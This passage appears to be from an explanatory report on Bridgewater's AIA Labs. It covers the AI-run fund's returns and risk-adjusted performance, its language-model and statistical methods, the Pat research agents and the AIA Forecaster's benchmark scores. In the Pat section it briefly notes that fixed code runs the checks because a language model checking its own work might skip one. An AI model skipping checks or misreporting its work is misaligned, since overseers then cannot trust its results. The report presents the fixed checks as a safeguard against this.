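Journalists have given different accounts of who led the lab. In December 2023 Chan described Sekhon as "at the helm". Two years later Sen (2025) wrote for Reuters that Jensen and Sekhon led the team together. When Sekhon left in March 2026, Sen named only Jensen as the lab's leader and reported that Sekhon had held no investing responsibilities. These accounts are compatible if Sekhon directed the scientific research and Jensen was responsible for the clients' money.

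Bridgewater's staff biographies support that reading, because they credit other people with the investment research and the technology. Bridgewater's *Nina Lozinski* describes her as co-head of AI and machine-learning investment strategy, who "jointly leads investment research decisions" in the lab. Jensen asked Lozinski, then 27, to help launch the lab in 2023, after she had led his research team for two years. Bridgewater's *Aaron Linsky* describes him as the lab's first chief technology officer and credits him with building the platform that runs its research and strategies.

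The lab began with six people. The Wealth Advisor put the number at 20 shortly before the fund opened, and Bridgewater's *Aspen Institute Selects Nina Lozinski for Its 2026 Technology Leaders Initiative* gives a total of more than 50 scientists, engineers and investors by 2026.

Bridgewater has not publicly named a new chief scientist for the lab. Bridgewater's March 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Product Engineer, AIA Labs*, still listed Jensen and Sekhon as leaders. A later version, which a jobs website took down on 11 May, listed only Jensen. The lab's main web page, *AIA Labs*, also lists only Jensen as its leader.

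Daniel Kang is an author of all four technical studies summarized on that page and dated between June and August 2026, and Yuxuan Zhu is an author of three. The studies' subjects include training language models to filter information for investors and to turn questions into database queries. They show that the lab's research continued without Sekhon, but not that Kang or Zhu took over his job.

### The size of the fund

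People familiar with the fund told Basak that it would start with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. Bridgewater gave a figure of $1.6 billion "in nominal terms" for the same day. Investment firms sometimes restate their assets as if every client had chosen the same level of risk. The word "nominal" suggests that Bridgewater had not done so, which might explain the difference, though neither source confirms it.

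By the end of 2025 Sen described a $5 billion fund, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had raised more than that. *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* (Sen, 2026) put the figure at about $4.5 billion in July 2026. A fund that held $5 billion in January and then gained 8 percent would have had $5.4 billion by July, so clients may have withdrawn several hundred million dollars. Some or all of the decline could instead reflect a difference in what the sources counted, because press reports often don't distinguish the money a fund has raised since it opened from the money it currently manages.

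*Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*, a profile in an online directory of hedge funds, lists $3.3 billion in gross assets, 14 owners and a minimum investment of $10 million. It draws on information that Bridgewater submitted to the US securities regulator on 30 March 2026. Investors outside the United States owned 64 percent of the company. The company is a master fund, which usually means that other funds collect clients' money and pass it on, so there could be more than 14 clients. It may also be one of several vehicles for the strategy, which would explain why its assets are below $4.5 billion.

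### Published returns

Bridgewater does not publish the fund's returns, so the available figures come from people who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. Besides the articles already mentioned, InvestmentNews' *Bridgewater soars 26% to lead pack of biggest hedge funds* (2025) gives results for the first nine months of 2025.

| Period | AIA Macro | Pure Alpha | S&P 500 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
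| January to September 2025 | 6.5% | 26.4% | 14% | InvestmentNews |
| 1 January to 29 December 2025 | 11.9% | 33% | 16.97% | Sen |
| Full year 2025 | 11% | 34% | not given | Institutional Investor |
| January to June 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 9.67% | Sen |
| January to September 2026 | 16.4% (to 29 September) | 18.4% | not given | Hedgeweek |

The two results for late 2025 differ slightly. AIA Macro may have lost a little in the last two trading days of the year, or the sources may have used different estimates.

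AIA Macro's 2025 return was modest compared with its peers. The average macro hedge fund had gained 14.96 percent by the end of November, according to a Goldman Sachs report that Sen cited. InvestmentNews listed the returns of 23 large hedge funds for the first nine months, and AIA Macro came 21st, ahead of only Citadel's main fund and one run by Winton. Its best reported quarter was the third quarter of 2026, when it returned about 7.7 percent, raising its gain from 8.1 percent at the end of June to 16.4 percent in late September. Hedgeweek called that quarter difficult for many hedge funds.

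From its start in late 2023, the strategy returned an average of 11.3 percent a year through the middle of 2026 and 13.2 percent a year through late September. Both averages include the trial with Pure Alpha's money, so they are not the returns of outside clients, who could invest only from July 2024.

None of these sources gives a separate figure for 2024, but the averages allow an estimate. A return of 13.2 percent a year for a little under three years compounds to about 42 percent. Removing the gains of 11 percent in 2025 and 16.4 percent in 2026 leaves

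1.42 ÷ (1.11 × 1.164) ≈ 1.10,

or about 10 percent from late 2023 to the end of 2024. Depending on the exact starting date, the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 12 percent. The 11.3 percent average leads to nearly the same answer, which suggests that the two press reports are consistent.

In November 2026 the German finance site finanzen.net summarized the record in *Bridgewater* (2026) as the AI beating the market but not yet the firm's own fund managers. If "the market" means the S&P 500, the table contradicts the claim about the market for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The comparison with the fund managers needs an adjustment for risk.

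### Adjusting for risk

Funds that take more risk should earn more over time, so a fair comparison has to account for volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's yearly returns. A fund with a volatility of 15 percent should have a return within 15 percentage points of its long-run average in about two years out of three.

Bridgewater offers some strategies at several levels of risk and puts the level in the name. Institutional Investor attributed the 34 percent return to "Pure Alpha 18 Percent" and the 11 percent return to "AIA Labs 15". Bridgewater confirmed in its 2024 note that 18 percent is a volatility level. The 15 in the AIA fund's name very probably means the same thing. These are targets, and a fund's actual volatility can be higher or lower.

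An investor could reduce Pure Alpha's risk from 18 to 15 percent by putting five sixths of the money into the fund and keeping one sixth in cash. With cash earning about 4 percent, the return for 2025 would have been

(5/6 × 34%) + (1/6 × 4%) ≈ 29%.

AIA Macro returned 11 percent at the same target, so its lower risk explains only about 5 points of the 23-point gap with Pure Alpha.

In 2026, by contrast, the machine-run fund did about as well as the human-run one for the risk it aimed to take, assuming that Hedgeweek's figures refer to the same versions of the funds. Five sixths of Pure Alpha's 18.4 percent, plus a little interest, comes to just under 16 percent, slightly less than AIA Macro's 16.4 percent. The summary by finanzen.net is correct for the raw returns but doesn't adjust for risk.

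The two funds also had similar returns in 2024. Pure Alpha lost 7.6 percent in 2023 and compounded at 11 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which implies a gain of roughly 10 percent in 2024, close to the estimate for AIA Macro. Nearly all of Pure Alpha's lead since then comes from 2025, its best year since 2010. Pure Alpha returned less than 3 percent a year between 2012 and 2024, according to InvestmentNews, so those years would have given investors a very different opinion of Bridgewater's human investors.

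### Does the fund generate alpha?

Sekhon has claimed that AIA Labs generates alpha, and Bridgewater has claimed the same on the lab's web page. A fund that moves little with shares can earn alpha even in a year when shares do better, so trailing the S&P 500 does not disprove the claim.

A careful calculation of alpha also subtracts the interest on cash. Macro funds trade largely through contracts that require only a small deposit, so most of their money can earn interest whatever the managers do. If R is the fund's return, C the return on cash, M the market's return and β the fund's beta, then

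alpha = R − C − β(M − C).

For 2025, R was about 11 percent, C about 4 percent and M about 17 percent. If AIA Macro did not tend to move with shares, its beta was zero and its alpha was 11 − 4 = 7 percent. With a beta of 0.3, its alpha was 7 − 0.3 × (17 − 4) = 3.1 percent, and with a beta of about 0.54, its alpha was about zero. None of the reports on the fund's returns gives its beta, so it is unclear from them which case is closest to the truth.

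A macro fund can also profit from a general rise in gold or bonds without any skill in choosing when to buy them, so a proper test would compare AIA Macro with several markets at once, not only shares. Owning a broad mix of assets was very profitable in 2025. Bridgewater's All Weather fund, which holds such a mix rather than betting on which assets will do best, gained 20.4 percent that year up to 29 December, according to Sen. AIA Macro earned 11.9 percent over the same period.

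Even a correctly measured alpha of 7 percent for one year would be weak evidence of skill. A very good strategy might have a true excess return, beyond cash and market movements, that averages 0.8 times its volatility over the long run. At a volatility of 15 percent, that is an extra 12 percent in an average year.

Investors can test such a record with a t-statistic, which is the average excess return divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an average. If σ is the yearly volatility and T the number of years, the standard error is σ/√T. The expected t-statistic is therefore

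t = 0.8σ ÷ (σ/√T) = 0.8√T.

By convention, a t-statistic of 2 counts as reasonable evidence, because a strategy with no skill would end up that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5 percent of the time. Setting 0.8√T equal to 2 gives T = 6.25 years. After one year, the expected t-statistic is only 0.8, and about one in five strategies with no skill would do at least that well by luck.

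After 6.25 years the strategy's *expected* t-statistic is 2, so there is roughly an even chance that its actual t-statistic will be lower and the wait longer. It would take about 12.6 years to have a four-in-five chance of reaching 2. Monthly or daily returns would measure a fund's beta and volatility more precisely but would not shorten the wait, because the precision of an average return depends on how many years the record covers.

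AIA Macro's record is well short of this standard. Its return of 13.2 percent a year since late 2023 is about 9 points more than cash. If its beta was zero and its actual volatility was 15 percent, the ratio of excess return to volatility was 0.6. Over about 2.8 years that gives a t-statistic of

0.6 × √2.8 ≈ 1.0.

An unskilled fund would do at least this well about 16 percent of the time. If the fund's actual volatility was only 10 percent, the t-statistic would rise to about 1.5, still below 2.

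Averages that include the strategy's successful trial are also likely to overstate its true return. Bridgewater tried the strategy with its clients' existing money before offering it separately, and might not have opened the fund if the trial had gone badly. By September 2026, outside clients had experienced only two and a quarter years of the record.

Sekhon could see the fund's daily returns and market exposures, so he had better evidence than the public does, but he also had an interest in the lab's success. The published figures are consistent with his statement and are about what one would expect from a moderately skilful fund, though a fund with no skill and some luck could also have produced them.

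Even a longer record would not show how much of the fund's returns came from machine learning. Bridgewater acknowledges that AIA Labs "did not start from scratch". It inherited a database covering every major economy, a large collection of the firm's written reasoning about markets, and feedback from experienced investors. Outsiders cannot measure what machine learning added because they cannot observe what the same data and people would have earned without it.

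### The case for distinct returns

Bridgewater has argued from the beginning that the AIA fund should offer clients something different from Pure Alpha. Jensen told Chan in 2023 that he expected a "unique source of alpha" uncorrelated with markets or other sources of alpha. If he is right, the fund can be worth owning even when Pure Alpha earns more, because one will often gain when the other loses.

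Suppose that two funds each have an excess return of 0.5 times their volatility, and that a client takes equal risk in both. If ρ is the correlation between their returns, the ratio for the combined investment is

0.5 × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

This is 0.71 if the funds are uncorrelated, a large improvement over either fund alone. If their correlation is 0.8, it is only 0.53, and the second fund adds almost nothing.

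Bridgewater's argument rests mainly on a difference in method. The firm told Institutional Investor that in AIA, people train a machine that determines the rules for investing, while in its other strategies, AI helps people turn their own intuition into rules. A machine that learns its own rules might notice patterns that people miss, or miss ones that they find obvious, and either would lead it to make different trades.

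The returns give this argument some support. AIA Macro gained about 11 percent in 2025, a third of Pure Alpha's return, but both funds earned 8.1 percent in the first half of 2026, so AIA Macro was not simply a smaller copy of Pure Alpha. The 2025 returns alone would not have shown this, because a fund that always earned a third of Pure Alpha's return would be perfectly correlated with it. A few returns that each cover six months or more cannot establish how closely the two funds move together. Monthly returns could, but Bridgewater has not released them.

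The funds may also become more alike, because Jensen oversees both and they draw on the same research. Bridgewater says that Linsky, who built the lab's technology, now has the job of extending it across the whole Alpha Engine. The lab says on its web page that insights and tools flow back into Pure Alpha, and that the boundary between human and artificial intelligence in investment research "will dissolve". The more AIA Labs improves the work of Bridgewater's human investors, the harder it will be to keep the two funds' returns distinct.

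## How AIA Labs uses machine learning to invest

AIA Labs uses language models to generate possible explanations for market movements and statistical models to test those explanations against past data. Bridgewater has outlined this design but has not published its tests, its risk limits or its rules for turning a conclusion into a trade. The fullest account is a podcast interview with Jensen, which Bridgewater published as *Co-CIO Greg Jensen on AI, Our Outlook, and Optimistic Pricing* (2023). He gave it a year before the fund opened to clients, so parts of the process have probably changed.

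### Why markets are hard for machine learning

Machine learning works best with many examples that resemble the cases a model will be used on, and markets provide few such examples. Jensen said that economic cycles last around seven years and debt cycles can last 70. A century of monthly data for one country has 1,200 rows but covers only about 14 economic cycles. Data from other countries add less than one might expect, because recessions often hit many countries at once.

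The data are also noisy. A very good trading rule might have a yearly excess return of 0.8 times its volatility, but over a single month that ratio is only 0.8 ÷ √12, or about 0.23. If returns follow a bell curve, even this rule loses money in about 41 percent of months.

A computer that searches through enough rules will therefore find some that worked by luck. If a researcher tries 1,000 unrelated and worthless rules on 20 years of data, the best of them will have a t-statistic of about 3.2 on average. Its ratio of return to volatility will be

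3.2 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.72,

which is nearly as good as that of the excellent rule. Statisticians call the mistake of learning such accidents overfitting.

Even a real pattern can disappear once traders act on it. If shares reliably rose on the first trading day of each month, traders would buy them the day before, and the rise would move or vanish. Jensen said that trading algorithms had changed markets, which made the earlier history less relevant.

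His example of what can go wrong was Zillow, an American property company that used AI to predict house prices and bought homes that looked cheap. Zillow had prices for a huge number of homes, but only over a fairly short period, so it underestimated how much the economic cycle could affect them all at once. It also bid against people who knew the properties better, so when it won an auction, the other bidders had often noticed a problem missing from its data.

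Machine learning is better suited to very short-term trading, where data are plentiful and a model's mistakes show up quickly. Some of Bridgewater's first uses of machine learning were for monitoring transaction costs. But Jensen warned that plentiful data can also mislead, saying that a record of every heartbeat over 49 years is irrelevant when the heart attack comes.

### Two kinds of model

The lab's statistical models learn from tables in which each row might be a month and each column a quantity such as inflation or the price of oil. They can measure precisely how these quantities moved together in the past. But they have no information about what the columns mean, so they cannot infer that a pandemic or a war has made an old relationship unreliable.

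Language models, by contrast, have learned from a vast amount of writing about economies, including accounts of greed and panic, and can suggest why prices might move. They also make things up, and in 2023 Jensen considered them poor judges of whether a theory was true. He called using them alone to pick stocks "hopeless". He described statistical models as "good at being precise about the past, but terrible about the future".

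Jensen still thought language models were good enough to be useful when combined with statistical ones. Bridgewater had given language models the tests it uses for its own investment associates. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the then-available version of Anthropic's Claude performed at about the level of a first-year associate, and GPT-4 did significantly better than the average one. A firm can run a very large number of copies of such a model at once, and Jensen wanted statistical checks to catch their errors.

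In its 2024 note on the fund, Bridgewater described its statistical models as "de-optimized" without defining the word. The word probably means that the lab deliberately fits the models less closely to past data to limit overfitting. A common way to do this is to average many plausible rules instead of choosing the one with the best record.

The lab relies partly on other companies for language models. Basak named OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity as suppliers when the fund opened. Linsky, then the lab's chief technology officer, discussed using several models through Amazon Bedrock in a conversation published by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Bedrock offers models from different companies. Neither source explains what the lab uses each model for.

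The lab also trains language models itself. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, five Bridgewater researchers tested models on six tasks that involve filtering financial documents, such as deciding whether a news article would interest a macro investor. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini agreed with Bridgewater's investors only about half the time when the instructions just stated the task. With better instructions, the best of them agreed 78.2 percent of the time.

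The researchers then took Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and trained it by rewarding answers that matched the investors' judgements. Its accuracy reached 84.7 percent, which cut the error rate from 21.8 to 15.3 percent, and each task cost about a fourteenth as much. Much of the work went into the training examples. Non-experts had labelled the first set, often wrongly, so the researchers trained a model on those labels and sent experts only the examples where the model disagreed with the labels.

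These percentages measure agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether the chosen documents led to profitable trades. They apply to commercial models available in the first half of 2026. Bridgewater considers the new model accurate enough for daily work but has not disclosed whether the AIA fund uses it. Filtering documents is among an analyst's simplest tasks, and the best model still got about 15% wrong.

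### From an idea to a trade

According to Basak, before the fund opened the lab asked its system how asset prices would change if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Bridgewater has not published the answer, but the question can illustrate the process Jensen described.

A language model might propose that tariffs would raise import prices, leading the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates high, which would push bond prices down. It might also propose that tariffs would slow the economy, leading to lower rates and higher bond prices. A statistical model would check both theories against earlier tariff increases and suggest refinements. A language model would then explain the results to a person or another AI system, who could object or ask for more tests, and the cycle would repeat.

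Jensen also described testing what a model's conclusion depends on by adding or removing information and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If a model's explanation for its bond forecast is inflation, but the forecast stays the same without the inflation data, inflation is probably not the real reason.

The table separates what Bridgewater, Jensen and Basak's sources have disclosed from what remains unknown.

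| Step | Documented | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The lab draws on Bridgewater's economic and market database, and language models read text | Which figures and documents the fund uses |
| Causal explanation | Language models propose theories | The instructions they receive and how many theories they produce |
| Statistical test | Statistical models check whether a theory held in the past | The tests, the standard for passing, and any correction for the number of theories tried |
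| Review | Language models explain the results, and people or other AI systems question them | Who or what makes the final judgement |
| Risk check | People help manage risk, and Bridgewater also uses AI tools for this | Limits on losses and borrowing, and who can overrule the machine |
| Trade | Machine learning is the main basis for decisions, and people help carry them out | How a conclusion becomes a position, how large it is and how long the fund holds it |

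How AIA Labs corrects for the number of theories it tests may be the most important missing detail. Language models can produce theories far faster than people, and if a lab tests 1,000 of them, a worthless one can look excellent by chance. A lab could guard against this by demanding much stronger evidence or reserving some data for a final test. Jensen spoke of a "rigorous statistical backdrop" but named no specific method.

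In 2023 the lab deliberately gave its models little of Bridgewater's own thinking. Jensen said that training them on more of it would quickly produce something very similar to Bridgewater, and that the lab was already getting good results while reaching very different conclusions from the firm's. This supports his claim that the fund can earn distinct returns. But Bridgewater now lists its written reasoning about markets and its investors' feedback among the lab's foundations, so the models may now depend more on the firm's thinking.

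### How causal reasoning is meant to help

Many statistical methods assume that observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If that were true of markets, a model could learn from the 1990s and apply the results directly to the 2020s. Bridgewater argues that new technologies, crises and policies make this assumption unreliable for markets, and that investors therefore need to understand why prices move.

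Jensen's account of his mistake in 2022 and 2023 illustrates the argument and its limits. In the past, when share prices fell and short-term interest rates rose, households saved more. Companies then lost revenue and laid people off, which led households to save even more and brought on a recession. Jensen expected the steep rate rises of 2022 to have a similar effect. But government spending in 2020 and 2021 had left households with so much cash that they kept spending, and the American economy was still strong in mid-2023.

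A model that had learned only that recessions tend to follow steep rate rises would have made the same mistake, and its users would have had little idea why. An investor with a causal account can check each link, and would have seen from the household saving figures that the first one no longer held. But Jensen admitted that he understood this only in hindsight. Somebody still has to think of the condition that might make a link fail. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about household finances could suggest one, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of model.

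A theory stated in causal terms can still be false. There have been few large tariff increases, and they differed in the state of the economy, the goods affected and the response of other countries. Sekhon's warning about weak research designs therefore applies. Bridgewater's descriptions of the lab do not mention genetic matching, the X-learner or natural experiments, so it is unclear whether the statistical test uses the methods he developed as an academic or whether he mainly contributed a general way of thinking.

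### Pat, the research assistant

The lab has disclosed much more about Pat, short for Pocket Analyst Tool, which answers research questions for Bridgewater's human investors. Three employees, Brendan McManus, Michael Ran and Santi Weight, presented it in May 2026 at a conference held by the software company LangChain. The recording appears as "Building Pat, the AI Pocket Analyst Tool" in LangChain's *Interrupt 2026* (2026).

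Bridgewater (2026) says that Pat belongs to AIA Labs and describes all three speakers as coming from the lab. In the translated talk published in 华尔街见闻's *桥水的“AI改革”*, McManus introduced himself as head of Bridgewater's applied AI team, which is probably part of the lab, though Bridgewater has not explained the relationship. He also said that Pat is not directly involved in trading, so its design is not evidence of how the AIA fund chooses investments.

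Pat consists mainly of two agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out several steps on their own. ZenML's *Building PAT* (2026), a detailed summary of the talk, describes roughly the following process:

1. An investor asks a question, such as whether a conflict in the Middle East will repeat the oil shocks of the past. The chat agent asks for clarification and searches Bridgewater's data and documents.
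2. The chat agent and the investor agree on a plan. It lists every table that the analysis will produce, the columns in each table and the connections between them.
3. The coding agent turns each task in the plan into a short program. It writes all the programs at the same time, so a plan with 20 tasks takes no longer to code than one with three.
4. Ordinary software runs the programs and compares the results with the plan. If they don't match, Pat edits the code and tries again.
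5. Pat checks whether the numbers and charts look sensible, then gives the investor an interactive report.

The fourth step uses fixed code because a language model running its own checks might skip one. Weight, the technical lead, compared the design to a compiler, a program that predictably translates code into another form. In the team's tests, two agents working from the same plan produced identical code 95 percent of the time.

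That figure measures consistency, not accuracy, since two agents can make the same mistake. The fixed checks compare the results with the plan, so they can miss an error in the plan itself. If the plan calls for data on oil production when the question depends on oil exports, the code can pass every check and still give the wrong answer. The investor's review of the plan is therefore an important safeguard.

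Finding the right data was another weak point. The database holds tens of millions of series, many with similar names. Pat's search was initially right about half the time. The team raised its accuracy to about 90 percent by having the agent check what a human researcher would check, including the currency, how often the figures appear and whether the values are plausible. This is a large improvement, but a complicated analysis needs several series. If one requires five and the errors are independent, the chance of finding all five correctly is

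0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

compared with 0.03 at the old accuracy. Later checks may catch some of the remaining errors.

Investors can also correct Pat by clicking a button marked "Teach". An agent then writes a test that reproduces the mistake and changes Pat's instructions or software until Pat passes. The agent reruns the older tests to check that nothing else has broken, then sends the proposed change to the team. If the team accepts the change, every user gets it.

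Pat saves the data series it produces in the database it searches, so people and agents can build on each other's work in later analyses. An undetected error could spread in the same way. Hundreds of investors were using Pat daily by May 2026. ZenML noted that the speakers did not give error rates for complete analyses or describe cases where Pat performed badly.

### The problem of hindsight

Testing a theory on historical data is convincing only if the theory was not derived from the same data. Suppose a researcher asks a language model trained in 2023 to choose shares as if it were January 2020. The model might avoid airlines because its training text describes the pandemic, and the strategy would appear to do very well in a historical test. It would have no such advantage with events after its training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu warn that this kind of memory can affect any use of language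 models in which knowing about later events would change the answer.

The lab reduces the problem by using a statistical model to check the language model's theories against data, but the theories may already reflect hindsight. A language model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis might propose that heavy mortgage lending endangers banks. If a statistical model then tests that theory on data that include 2008, the theory will pass partly because the crisis inspired it. Human investors have the same problem, since the people who write Bridgewater's rules also remember 2008. But a language model has learned about far more events than any person remembers, and it is harder to establish which of them influenced a particular theory.

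Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Removing identifying details.** Lopez-Lira and colleagues convert a text into anonymous economic logic, so that the model has less chance of recognising the company or the event.
- **Limiting the training text.** Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained a series of models, each on text from before a given year. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, portfolios based on models of this kind did nearly as well as portfolios based on models with no time limit, which suggests that hindsight does not explain all the value of language models in investing.
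- **Comparing different periods.** Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, measures how much a model's results deteriorate from one market period to another, in order to distinguish prediction from memory.

Limiting the training text is the most direct solution, but models trained this way are far smaller than the best commercial ones. A fund cannot buy a current version of Claude or GPT trained only on text from 2007 or earlier.

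Bridgewater's public descriptions of AIA Labs mention two practices relevant to what language models remember, without addressing it directly. The first is how Bridgewater stores the figures that the models use. It calls its database "bitemporally-modeled", which normally means each entry has two dates, one for the period it describes and one for when the figure became available. For example, a government might first report that the economy grew by 1 percent in a quarter and later revise this to a fall of 0.5 percent. A historical test should use the first figure until the date of the revision. This keeps hindsight out of the data, but does not affect what a language model has learned from its training text.

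The second is trading with real money. Bridgewater argues that markets "cannot be hacked or memorized", which is true of future prices but not of past ones. Live trading therefore avoids hindsight, but a useful record takes many years to build. If the lab replaces its language models as better ones appear, part of that record will come from models it no longer uses.

Forecasts of individual events provide evidence much faster, because a forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a few months. The lab has tested a system called the AIA Forecaster on such questions, and its paper on the system includes checks for leaked information.

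## The AIA Forecaster and its test against human forecasters

The AIA Forecaster estimates the probability of events such as an election result, a policy decision or a product release. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that on one set of questions it was about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. On a harder set, it did somewhat worse than market prices. AIA Labs published the technical report in November 2025, four months before Sekhon left for DeepMind. He is the last of its fourteen authors, a position often given to the senior researcher on a scientific paper, but the report does not list each author's contribution.

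Judgmental forecasting draws on news and other text that statistical models cannot easily use, such as a report that the building next to a house for sale has started to tilt. Alur and colleagues tested language models on this task, using only yes-or-no questions.

### Measuring accuracy

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For n events,

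Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens. The score is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.163.

Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same ones.

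Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated, but they can still be of little use. Suppose 26 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 26 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.192. A second forecaster gives 20 events a 90 percent chance, and 18 of them happen. The same forecaster gives the other 80 events a 10 percent chance, and eight of them happen. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.09, because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

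### From ten forecasts to one

The system gives the same question to ten agents, each a copy of a language model that can search the news. Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, unless they note otherwise. Each agent chooses its own searches and reads the results before deciding what to look for next. In earlier systems, the model typically wrote a few search queries at the start and could not use the results to search further.

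The agents work separately and often disagree. One might miss an important article, another might start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened), and sometimes a model produces an odd answer. Averaging their forecasts reduces these errors. If two agents give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.53. The average forecast, 0.7, scores 0.49. If the event had happened, the mean score would have been 0.13, and the average forecast would have scored 0.09.

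A supervisor agent then reads the ten explanations and lists the points on which they disagree. It runs its own searches to settle them, for instance by checking a base rate or a factual claim, then produces a new forecast and rates its confidence in it. The new forecast replaces the average only if that rating is "high".

The last step is a correction called Platt scaling, which moves probabilities away from 50 percent:

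p′ = pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ], with a = √3 ≈ 1.73.

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and the ten agents' forecasts average 0.64. The supervisor finds that several agents overlooked a recent speech by the bank's governor, and raises the forecast to 0.70 with high confidence. The correction gives

0.70^1.73 ÷ (0.70^1.73 + 0.30^1.73) = 0.539 ÷ (0.539 + 0.124) ≈ 0.81.

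If the bank cuts rates, the correction improves the Brier score for this question from 0.09 to about 0.035. If the bank does not cut rates, the score worsens from 0.49 to about 0.66. The correction improves the average score only if events that the system rates at 70 percent happen more than about 76 percent of the time. It also worsens the score whenever the original forecast is on the wrong side of 50 percent.

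Alur and colleagues think the correction is necessary because language models hedge, probably as a result of training on human ratings of their answers. In one of their examples, o3 forecast whether a swimmer would keep a 14-year-old world record for another month. It calculated a more than 99 percent chance that the record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknowns. Their other example is weaker. The model gave a 60 percent chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but the forecast was reasonable because the index had risen in about 61 percent of past months.

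The superforecasters' combined forecasts were also too cautious, though less so than the AIA Forecaster's. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the human forecasts, the value of a that helped most was 1.72, almost exactly √3, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Combining forecasts is probably part of the cause. If each of ten forecasters has a different piece of evidence for an event, each may reasonably say 70 percent, while someone who had all the evidence would say 90.

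### The comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench is a public benchmark whose questions come partly from prediction websites and partly from data series such as share prices, weather records and chess ratings. Its creators had asked superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in 2024. Alur and colleagues used three versions of it:

- **The original set:** 498 questions, which the system had to answer as if the date were 21 July 2024.
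- **The market subset:** the 76 of those questions that came from prediction markets.
- **The updated set:** a snapshot of the benchmark from 14 August 2025, with 602 questions.

On average, eight superforecasters and 49 members of the public had answered each question in the original set. The table uses each group's median answer.

| Forecaster | Original set (498) | Updated set (602) | Market subset (76) |
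|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.0753 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | 0.0740 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1096 |
| Best earlier AI system on ForecastBench | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Public | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | 0.1035 |
| Market price | n/a | n/a | 0.0965 |

The AIA Forecaster was slightly ahead of the superforecasters on the two large sets and slightly behind on the small one. None of these differences is statistically significant (p = 0.15 for the original set, 0.09 for the updated set and 0.43 for the market subset), so they could easily arise between two equally accurate forecasters. The updated set is a later version of the same benchmark, so its result only weakly confirms the first.

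Alur and colleagues describe the system as "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters, which does not mean it was equally good. A test of only 76 questions can fail to detect a real difference between forecasters. The large question sets are good evidence for the narrower claim that the system was much better than the public and earlier AI systems, and that any disadvantage compared with the superforecasters was probably small.

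The mix of questions may have favoured the AIA Forecaster, because 422 of the 498 came from data series. For example, a computer can estimate the chance that a share price will be higher in a month by quickly looking up many past months, which a busy volunteer may not do. The superforecasters scored better on the 76 market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

### The comparison with market prices

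A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders collectively give the event a chance of about 30 percent. Prices in a liquid market, where people trade heavily, tend to reflect new information quickly. For example, after Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the market's probability of a release before the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 percent.

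Alur and colleagues built their own benchmark, MarketLiquid, from 322 markets on politics, economics, finance and technology. All closed between 2 April and 23 May 2025, after at least a week of trading and at least 5,000 contracts. The system forecast each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. It scored 0.1258, compared with 0.1324 for o3 alone and 0.1106 for the market price.

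The system trails the market by 0.015, more than four times its lead over the superforecasters on the original set. The p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Alur and colleagues could have called this a tie by the standard they applied to the superforecasters. They more cautiously describe it as a loss.

The test's results may also be less precise than reported. Five forecasts about the same market all depend on the same outcome, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The method Alur and colleagues describe treats questions separately and does not group them by market.

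The AIA Forecaster beat the market price on ForecastBench's 76 market questions, scoring 0.0753 to the market's 0.0965. In a separate experiment on those questions, it scored 0.075 when it could see the market price and 0.085 when it could not, so the 0.0753 appears to come from the version that saw the price. The version that did not see the price also beat the market, but the sample was small and came from markets that Alur and colleagues consider easier to beat.

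### How a weaker forecast can add information

On MarketLiquid, a weighted average of about one third AIA Forecaster and two thirds market price scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 or the AIA Forecaster's 0.126. To avoid overfitting, Alur and colleagues scored each question using weights chosen from the other questions.

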